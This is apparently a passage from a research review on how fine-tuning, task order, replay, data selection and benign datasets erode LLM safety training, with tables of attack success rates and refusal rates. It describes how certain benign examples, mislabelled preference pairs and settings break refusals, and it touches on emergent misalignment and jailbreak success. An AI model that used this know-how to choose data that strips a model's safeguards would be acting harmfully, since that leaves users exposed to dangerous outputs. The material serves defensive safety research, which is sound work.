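Every order made both models less safe, and the orders that ended with science questions did the most damage. On Llama, the science data raised ASR by 4.6 points as the first task but by 12.9 and 21.7 points as the last. On Mistral, it raised ASR by 13.3 points as the first task but by only 3.7 and 8.4 points as the last. Ending with code training sometimes reversed part of the damage, and in one order it lowered Mistral's ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%. A safety test after a single task can therefore be a poor predictor of how safe the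 model will be at the end of a sequence. Random variation is unlikely to explain the spread on Llama, since repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

The task training also made Llama more willing to answer harmless requests. It refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench before training and an average of 11.1% after training in three of the orders. At least part of the "forgetting" seems to be a general shift towards compliance.

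### Replaying safety examples

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier data into the later training. It can work in two ways. The model can train on the stored safe responses again, or it can learn to match the outputs that the original model gave on the same examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two with the loss

$$L = \text{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\text{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

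The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the task examples $X$ with responses $Y$. The second is the same loss on the replayed prompts $X_r$ with safe responses $Y_r$. The third is the mean squared difference between the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) and the original model's logits $Z_r$. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 switches each kind of replay off or on.

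Suppose the original model begins its reply to a burglary request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Supervised replay pushes "Sorry" towards 100%. Output matching trains the model to keep the 60/40 split, so it preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths.

The replay set had 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, and the model saw all 500 during each task. These are averages over three task orders:

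| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
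| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Output matching kept each model close to its starting point. This worked well for Llama, which was already fairly safe, but helped Mistral little, as it still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Combining the two methods kept Llama's attack success rate (ASR) as low as supervised replay alone did, with less than half the over-refusal on XSTest. On Mistral, the combination was slightly less safe than replay alone but modestly reduced refusals.

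None of this lowered task scores much. Mistral's final code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay. A developer who checked only task scores and ASR would therefore miss the main drawback of supervised replay.

The replay set held only prompts that the original model already handled correctly, which difficulty-based selection tends to discard. Training on them still cut Mistral's ASR by 51 points, so examples the model already gets right can have a large effect. However, over-refusal also jumped, which suggests that part of the drop in ASR came from a general tendency to refuse.

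In the two task orders tested, changing the replay set to equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points and raised its attack success rate (ASR) by 1 to 6 points. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they interleaved harmless prompts. The replay experiments used plain harmful requests and automatic judges, so they don't show whether replay also preserves resistance to jailbreaks.

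### An agent that kept its safety training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) mostly did not find the same erosion in agents, which are models that act through tools, despite expecting to. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks for the new dose instead of guessing it and updating the record.

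A further model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut built preference pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points and trained four open models with DPO, first on safety and then on helpfulness, or the reverse. The measure of how much safety survived was

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

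where $S$ and $H$ stand for training on safety or helpfulness alone, and $S,H$ for safety followed by helpfulness. If the three safety scores were 2.4 for both stages, 1.4 for helpfulness alone and 2.6 for safety alone, persistence would be $1.0/1.2$, or about 83%.

On average, 84% of safety remained after helpfulness training, with individual results between 64% and 105%. A value above 100% would mean that helpfulness training improved safety, but Plaut attributes those cases to noise. Only 4% to 11% of helpfulness remained on average after later safety training, depending on the setting of $\beta$ in DPO.

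Several things differ from the chat experiments:

- Safety here mostly means checking before acting, so a helpful agent need not become less safe. In the training data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated.
- The released models were unsafe on ToolEmu from the start, and Plaut had to add the safety that the later training then tested.
- Both stages used the same tasks, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado moved their models on to unrelated ones.
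- The later training used DPO, which penalises drift from the safety-trained model, instead of SFT.

The last difference probably doesn't explain the result because, as Plaut points out, the safety stage had the same penalty and still changed the models a great deal. The low correlation between the scores also doesn't explain why the models lost their helpfulness but kept their safety. Plaut leaves open the possibility that the helpfulness training was too weak, in which case it did little to test whether the effects of safety training last.

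Across all the training set-ups, gains in the agents' safety went with losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line. Yet some of the stronger models that supplied the training data scored well on both, often by gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. The combined training had far fewer usable pairs, so it may have had too little data to teach the agents this approach.

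### Does it help to put safety last?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, tested both orders on a chat model, Llama-3-SFT. They used DPO with ordinary preference pairs and then with data from their own method, MORA, which rewrites prompts so that each contains a harmful request and a harmless one. For example, one prompt combines a question about how to get a legally parked car towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy. The chosen response is the safe one with the highest reward-model score, which favours declining the harmful part and answering the rest well.

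In the table, harmlessness is the share of harmful prompts that got no harmful answer, and helpfulness is a win rate on which the starting model scores 50%. The mixed runs come from a different experiment in the same paper.

| Data | Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
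| Ordinary | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 56.15 | 71.05 | 63.60 |
| MORA | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 99.26 | 73.23 | 86.25 |
| MORA | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 99.79 | 64.38 | 82.09 |
| MORA | Mixed | 96.54 | 79.13 | 87.84 |

(The paper prints 86.67 for the last average, but the two scores beside it average 87.84.)

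Based on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, harmlessness training should come first with MORA data and last with ordinary data. But with either kind of data, the model did better on whichever goal it trained on last. MORA kept harmlessness above 99% in both orders, so only helpfulness could change the average much, and it was higher when trained last. Which order is best in this experiment therefore depends on how much room each score had to improve and on the decision to weight the two equally.

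Applying Plaut's formula to the ordinary pairs shows that only 35% of the harmlessness gain remained after helpfulness training, while 64% of the helpfulness gain remained after harmlessness training. This is the opposite of the pattern in agents. Both experiments used DPO with low-rank adaptation, so the training method alone evidently doesn't protect safety.

Order can also matter between two kinds of refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three chat models to decline questions beyond their knowledge and to decline unsafe requests. Their safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that look unsafe. These are averages over the three models:

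| Training | Refuses harmful (AdvBench) | Refuses harmless (XSTest) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 48.2% | 67.7 |
| Knowledge only | 41.9% | 61.0% | 67.2 |
| Safety only | 63.3% | 37.5% | 60.5 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 68.8% | 21.9% | 67.3 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 93.9% | 74.9% | 56.1 |
| Both, shuffled together | 65.7% | 24.7% | 60.7 |

Putting safety training first led to the most refusals of harmful prompts, but the models also refused three quarters of the harmless ones and lost general ability. Son and colleagues suggest that this order suppresses answers broadly. The knowledge data, which came last, may also have contributed, because training on it alone increased refusals of harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also share much of their internal representation, so training on one may strengthen the other.

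The absolute figures should be read with some caution. Son and colleagues found that the released Llama-3-8B refused 21% of AdvBench prompts, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the same model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of them. Some responses are neither refusals nor harmful, but about 78% would have to be neither for both figures to hold.

Even the effect of reordering ordinary tasks depends on the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares two orders of the same four tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly chosen task examples, the attack success rate was 7.8% in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With a method that penalises changes to important weights, it was 15.5% in the first order and 12.8% in the second. Selecting task examples by their gradients kept it at about 1% in both orders.

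The best-supported finding across these experiments is that ordinary training after safety training makes chat models less safe unless something counteracts it. The last stage also tends to have an outsized influence, though agents trained on safety first are a clear exception. These findings don't establish a general rule that safety training should come last. Putting it last reduced harmful answers with ordinary preference pairs but made almost no difference with MORA data. In Son and colleagues' experiment, it produced a model that refused fewer harmful prompts but was much more usable.

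### Safety data that resembles the later task

If a model must be trained further after safety training, the choice of safety data may affect how much of the safety training's effect remains. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests whether it matters how closely the safety data resembles the later task data. The safety data consisted of 7,774 harmful prompts with responses from a safe Llama model. The experiment ranked these examples by their cosine similarity to the task data, comparing the model's internal states at the last token of each example. It then trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions plus the most similar, the least similar or a random set of safety examples, before fine-tuning it on the task.

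The table shows the share of harmful answers after that fine-tuning. Alpaca is a set of general instructions, and SAMSum is a set of chat summaries. The list-style examples look harmless but are unusually damaging to safety.

| Safety data | Alpaca | SAMSum | List-style examples | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 55.7% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
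| 5,000 at random | 41.3% | 36.7% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

Safety training held up better with data unlike the task on three of the four tasks, by 3 to 5 points. The proposed explanation is that learning a task overwrites safety training more easily when the safety examples are narrow and similar to the task. The effect was small, and using all of the safety data helped more than using only the least similar part.

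The paper reports a gap of up to 10.33 points between the most and least similar data. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama on SAMSum, for example, the figures were 80.3% and 70.0%. But the larger models trained on similar data were already about 6 points less safe on average before fine-tuning on the task, so similarity may have weakened the initial safety training as well as its durability. Using the result also requires knowing the task in advance. A company that offers fine-tuning could instead keep several safe models and pick the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's.

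### Selection that looks good for one stage

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the similar and dissimilar sets had almost equal harmful rates before the task, 7.0% and 6.7%, and the difference appeared only later. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study this problem for fine-tuning in general. They call a selection method myopic if it improves results at the current stage but worsens them at later ones. In their controlled experiments, some methods that did well at first later slowed learning and increased forgetting, so the ranking of methods reversed.

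A safety team could run into this reversal by choosing the 1,000 refusals that lower ASR fastest today. If most of them cover one kind of jailbreak, the model might adapt poorly when the team adds another kind next month. Yang and colleagues propose an objective that combines the examples' immediate usefulness with how well the selection covers the data and how well it transfers to a stand-in for future tasks, and that penalizes concentrating on a few kinds of example. Choosing the stand-in is the hard part because it means guessing what the future tasks will be. Pharmacist, the selection method that simulates a later attack, already makes such a guess for one threat. Yang and colleagues designed their experiments to bring out the reversal, so the results are good evidence that it can happen but little evidence of how often it does in practice.

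### Safety data during pretraining

Safety training can also begin during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They started with safe text and added refusals and harmful text rewritten with explanations of the danger, either from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models, and starting at 20% held up best after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Starting from the beginning worked best with a decoding method that drafts several continuations and drops those the model associates with a harmful-content marker. Early starts did not reduce general ability, and with ordinary sampling they slightly reduced needless refusals. Models that started earlier also saw more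 safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. However, quantity alone can't explain why models that started later, and so saw less safety data, were sometimes safer.

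## Why a useful example can still teach harm

Every method for selecting or ordering examples needs a score, and the usual scores measure difficulty, loss, quality or reward. Pair E in the invented pool, in which a fluent answer explains how to make a dangerous mixture, could do well on most of them. The case for a separate check on harm has four steps:

1. Selection methods rank examples by difficulty, loss, quality or reward.
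2. These scores don't measure the behaviour that an example teaches.
3. An example can therefore score well and still teach harmful or unwanted behaviour.
4. So selection can raise the share of such examples in the training data.

The opening step only describes common practice. The claim that scores don't measure behaviour is true of general-purpose scores, but some scores do measure it. DataRx compares how strongly the reference response and the model's own response express refusal, and Pharmacist checks how training on an example affects the model's performance on held-out examples of good behaviour. A safety reward also measures behaviour, to the extent that the judge is accurate.

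Selecting training examples by score increases the share of harmful ones only if they tend to score higher than the rest, which depends on both the score and the dataset. If harmful examples score about the same as others on average, selection leaves their share roughly unchanged.

The DataRx experiments contain one such correlation. Earlier work had found that choosing the longest responses can improve general instruction tuning. When Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to the safety dataset Aegis, Llama and the other two models all ended up far less safe than with random selection. The attack success rate (ASR) was 57.3% rather than 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 83.1% rather than 37.8% for Mistral-7B. Refusals are usually short, so the longest responses in a safety dataset probably include many that comply.

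### What "chosen" and "rejected" mean

Preference data can have the same problem, because the response labelled better in a pair need not be safe. Kumar and colleagues' judge labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, it labelled 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. That share is high because "rejected" often means less helpful.

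The team describes the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", but its own totals don't support that for most pairs. The audit gives the share of unsafe chosen responses, the share of safe rejected ones and the share of pairs with a safe chosen and an unsafe rejected response. Simple subtraction gives the rest:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
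| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Few pairs in either dataset are inverted, because most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two harmful answers and most HH-RLHF pairs compare two harmless ones. But the 1.8% figure understates the problem in HH-RLHF. When one answer is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one is marked as worse in nearly a fifth of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with about 2% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

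The DPO loss shows what each kind of pair does. One training step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \log\rho_\theta(y_w)]\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the pair's weight, 0.5 at the start of training. The step makes the chosen response $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected response $y_l$, whichever of them is safe.

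In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a senator's home address. The rejected response declines, and the chosen one begins with "Sure". Suppose a model can give only these two responses and declines 90% of the time. If training raises the chosen response's logit (raw score) by 1 and lowers the refusal's by 1, the model declines only 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.60, so a developer watching the loss would think training was going well.

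A pair in which both answers are harmful has a less obvious effect. A model might refuse a request 98% of the time, give a mildly harmful answer 1.5% of the time and give a very harmful one 0.5% of the time. The same change in logits, with the milder answer as the chosen response, changes these figures to 95.8%, 4.0% and 0.2%. The very harmful answer becomes rarer, but the total share of harmful answers rises from 2% to 4.2%. If the very harmful answer had been the more common one at the start, the total would have fallen slightly. In a real network, responses also share parameters, so training on the pair could change the refusal's score as well.

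Inverted pairs can also look difficult. If the model already declines, its own response resembles the rejected one, and the margin that Staged-Competence uses to rank pairs is strongly negative. A method that favours hard pairs would favour the mislabelled ones. Kumar and colleagues filtered the data before computing any margins and kept only 11.8% of the pairs.

Such a severe filter may not always be necessary. Training on the whole DOG-DPO pool, including PKU-SafeRLHF, still made a Llama model much safer. Learning to prefer the milder of two harmful answers may also teach a model to prefer safe ones, or the cleaner pairs may have outweighed the rest. The audit also depends on one judge and a policy that covers four kinds of harm, so a stricter or looser policy would change the counts.

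### Selection as a change of weights

Selection can change a model's behaviour even when every label is correct. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, treat selection as a way of reweighting the training set. (The same three researchers studied the long-term effects of selection.) If example $i$ in a pool of $N$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the model trains on the loss

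$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Random selection gives every example an expected weight of $1/N$. Now let $a_i$ be 1 if a response has some property, such as being a refusal, and 0 if it doesn't. The share of the training data with that property is

$$\sum_i w_i a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i + \sum_i \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)a_i$$

The first term on the right is the property's share of the pool. The second is the change in that share due to selection, which is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the property. The change can be larger when the budget is small. If the kept examples have equal weights, a method that keeps a tenth of the pool can multiply a rare property's share by up to ten, and one that keeps a quarter can multiply it by up to four.

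To connect the data to behaviour, let $b$ be a list of measurements such as refusal rate and answer length. After one small training step, the difference between a model trained on selected data and one trained on random data is approximately

$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\, J\,(\bar g_{\text{selected}} - \bar g_{\text{random}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), $J$ describes how each behaviour responds to small changes in the parameters, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the data. Two selection methods can improve a task equally and still have average gradients that differ in the directions that affect refusal. This is almost a truism, because different data will generally produce a different model. Only an experiment can show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

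Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model on subsets of a pool of about 300,000 examples covering general instructions, mathematics, code and safety. They used the same number of training tokens and three random seeds for each method. Loss-based selection favoured examples that the current model predicted badly, quality-based selection favoured well-rated responses, and diversity-based selection favoured a wide range of topics. These are the results when each method kept 10% of the pool. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false premise or leading opinion.

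| Selection | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average answer, tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4 |

Loss-based and quality-based selection differ by 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in refusal of harmful requests. A developer who compared only task scores would see almost no difference between them. Loss-based selection also did worse than random choice on both safety measures, with fewer refusals of harmful requests and more of harmless ones. Quality-based selection increased both kinds of refusal. (A variant with a penalty for such shifts, Alignment-Aware Selection, stayed close to random selection on both.)

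The paper sums up these changes in a single drift score, but the reported values don't seem to fit its definition. The score divides each change by the spread of the same measurement across random seeds, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results, so it can't be smaller than any one of them. The reported drift for loss-based selection is 0.42, although answers grew by 18 tokens and refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.3 points. For the score to be that low, answer length would have to vary by at least 43 tokens between seeds and the refusal rate by at least 10 points, whereas task scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. An unstated rescaling could explain the mismatch, but the raw rates are safer evidence.

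The paper gives a spread across seeds only for the task scores, not for the raw rates. It counts a behaviour as changed if a 95% bootstrap interval, found by resampling the three paired results, excludes zero. With three seeds, this happens whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would occur by chance a quarter of the time. If refusal rates vary between seeds about as much as the ASR did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the 8.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4.3-point drop from random selection could be.

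Zeng and colleagues also argue that the mix of selected data predicts the direction of the change. This holds for length and sycophancy. Loss-based selection raised the share of long answers to 1.42 times its level in the pool and the share of responses that agree with the user's premise to 1.31 times. But it also raised the share of responses with refusal markers to 1.25 times, and the model then refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests contain these markers too, and they may account for the increase. The high-loss examples may also have included harmful compliance like that in pair E. Either explanation would fit the results and suggests that counting refusals is a poor way to check what a selection will teach.

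### Damage from data with no harmful content

Benign data is a harder problem because neither the text nor the label shows the risk. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing that fine-tuning on Alpaca makes models refuse less, and it finds similar damage in models that process sound. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters help little, because they look for explicitly harmful text.

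He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some benign examples do more damage than others. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 0% on 520 harmful instructions. They ranked ordinary training examples by their similarity to known harmful examples, as measured inside the model, and fine-tuned the model on sets of 100. They counted an attack as successful only if an automatic judge gave the answer the highest of five harm ratings. The "chosen" row shows the more damaging of two rankings for each dataset.

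| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen examples | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced an ASR of 65.8%, so the chosen Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as harmful ones. The 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, under the ranking that also used safe responses as a reference, produced only 3.8%. An example's text can therefore be a very poor guide to its effect. The chosen examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics. The ASR after training on random Alpaca examples had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs, but the gap is far larger.

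*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributed most of the damage to unusual examples in benign datasets.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for damaging examples in a full-sized training set, the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses to find examples that would push a model in a similar direction. Removing the 20% that matched most closely reduced the success of GCG jailbreak attacks by up to 22%, which was more than removing examples flagged by a language-model judge did. The closest matches included failed attempts to use tools, arithmetic told as a story, and coding tasks answered directly. Because the team removed them all at once, the result shows that they were more damaging as a whole, but not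 that any particular kind of example was responsible.

The same team tested whether gradients can link examples to harm on an unrelated subject. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions that don't involve code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Insecure code had already misaligned both models, so the test found a connection after the fact and doesn't show that a developer could have predicted the harm before training.

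The recurring link with mathematics doesn't hold for every model either. In the DataRx experiments, which used the same settings for seven tasks, the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K did the most damage to Llama-3-8B (31.0% ASR after training) but the least to Qwen2.5-7B (15.6%). A list of risky topics compiled from tests on one model could therefore mislead the developer of another.

### When any examples will do

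*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that a few bad examples cause the damage. The researchers fine-tuned safe models on sets of 100 benign examples, chosen for gradients that conflicted strongly with safety, for gradients that conflicted little, or at random. All three kinds of set damaged safety to a comparable degree, with attack success rates of up to 85.7%. Strongly conflicting examples are therefore enough to break a model's safety, but they aren't necessary.

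Their explanation starts with how narrowly refusal depends on the model's parameters. They measured how much small parameter changes in different directions affect the probability of a correct response. In the model before safety training, the strongest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After safety training, 100 benign examples made the worst-case sensitivity in one part of the last layer 11.2 times as high for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for science questions. A small update can then disrupt refusal while leaving most knowledge intact.

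The model also seems to keep its ability to recognise harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning, the team decoded the model's internal state layer by layer and found that the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the ASR without any further training. On this account, almost any ordinary example can do damage because it teaches the model to answer.

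This is hard to reconcile with the low ASR that He and colleagues found after training on random examples, but the two experiments used different models, test requests and judges. There may also be a ceiling effect. If training on random examples already removes most of a model's refusals, training on chosen ones can't remove many more. The choice of examples probably matters most for models that still refuse harmful requests after training on ordinary data, but not after training on the most damaging part of it.

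### Training settings as the culprit

Another objection is that much of the harm comes from how developers train the model. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and adjusted the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined in each update. The ASR fell from 16.0% to 4.6% with Dolly as the training data, and from 18.5% to 8.1% with Alpaca. They describe safe behaviour as a basin in parameter space and argue that large or noisy updates push the model out of it.

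They reached an even lower ASR, 2.7% on Dolly, by keeping a running average of the model's parameters during training. It isn't clear why this works as described. In the printed formula, each update keeps a quarter of the old average and takes the rest from the current model, so after ten updates the original parameters would have less than a millionth of the weight. The average would then hardly hold the model near its safe starting point.

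Better settings did not solve the problem for every model or attack. These are the results after training on Dolly, where the last two columns use disguised harmful requests and complex harmless ones from WildJailbreak:

| Model and settings | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
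| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3-3B, standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Phi-3-3B, tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |

The figure of under 5% is for plain requests to the Llama model. The tuned models still complied with about half to two thirds of the disguised requests, although some of that weakness may predate the fine-tuning. They also answered fewer harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general.

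Other results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset matters. When they fine-tuned the model on ORCA, another instruction dataset, the ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca at similar sizes. ORCA was slightly more similar than the other two to a set of safety data, but the researchers consider the similarity too low to explain the difference.

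All of these accounts fit the formula for a single training step, in which the change in behaviour depends on the learning rate $\eta$, the model's sensitivity $J$ and the average gradient $\bar g$ of the data. Kim and colleagues mainly changed the size and noise of the updates, Guo and colleagues studied the model's sensitivity, and the work on damaging examples changed the gradient. A lower learning rate shrinks both the harmful part of each update and the part that teaches the task.

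In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The higher rate reduced safety much more on all three models and most tasks, which supports the objection. But it also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy has a reason to choose the more dangerous setting. Mistral, which already answered 65.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before fine-tuning, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

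The data still made a large difference when the settings stayed the same. With the higher rate throughout, random BeaverTails examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR from 19.1% to 50.1%, a harmful effect also seen in Llama. The same number of examples chosen by DataRx lowered it from 19.1% to 12.3%. The optimiser can't explain the gap between the two mixed runs, because they differed only in about one example in a hundred.

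## Gates that score examples before training

A gate has two parts: a risk score $r_i$, which estimates how much harm example $i$ would teach, and a rule that turns this score into a multiplier $g_i$ between 0 and 1. If an example's usefulness earns it a weight of $q_i$, the model trains on it with weight

$$w_i = q_i\,g_i, \qquad \text{for instance with} \quad g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } r_i > \tau \end{cases}$$

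This rule is a hard cut-off at the threshold $\tau$. A soft gate lowers $g_i$ gradually as the risk rises.

Unlike a difficulty or quality score, a gate's risk score concerns the behaviour that an example teaches. A fluent burglary guide could score high on all three. Take three invented examples:

| Example | Usefulness | Risk | Usefulness − 0.2 × risk | Usefulness − 1 × risk | Cut-off at risk 0.5 |
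|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.10 | Removed |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Kept |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Kept |

A still ranks first with the small penalty, but the large one exceeds the threshold of about 0.43 at which B overtakes A. Even the large penalty only moves A to the bottom of the list, so a developer with room for all three examples would still train on it, whereas the cut-off removes A however useful it is. An easy-to-hard curriculum then orders the remaining examples by difficulty. If B has a difficulty of 0.7 and C has a difficulty of 0.4, C comes before B.

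Many gates remove a fixed share of the pool, often the riskiest 20%. If that share is badly chosen, the gate will make mistakes however accurate its risk scores are. In a pool of 1,000 examples, removing 20% discards at least 150 harmless examples if only 50 are harmful, and leaves in at least 200 harmful ones if 400 are.

Gates differ mainly in whether they score an example's risk from its text alone or by predicting what training on it would do to a particular model. The difference matters most for benign data, where the text shows little sign of risk.

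### Content classifiers

The simplest gate runs each example through a safety classifier or asks a language model whether the example is harmful. It needs no reference examples and no access to the model that the developer will train. This may be enough for openly harmful text like pair E.

It is much less reliable on benign data. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to rank two ordinary instruction datasets, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from either end of each ranking. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of plain harmful requests.

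| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 rated safest | 18.8% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 rated riskiest | 43.8% | 82.5% |

The classifier's ranking was useful on Alpaca, but on Dolly, training on the examples it rated safest did far more damage than training on random ones. A developer working with Dolly would have done better to pick examples at random than to use the gate.

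Filtering with a language-model judge did no better on a larger dataset. Reddy and colleagues used a judge to grade every example in Tulu 3 for safety, then removed the fifth it rated least safe. GCG jailbreak attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the remaining examples, compared with 47.7% against one trained on the full dataset.

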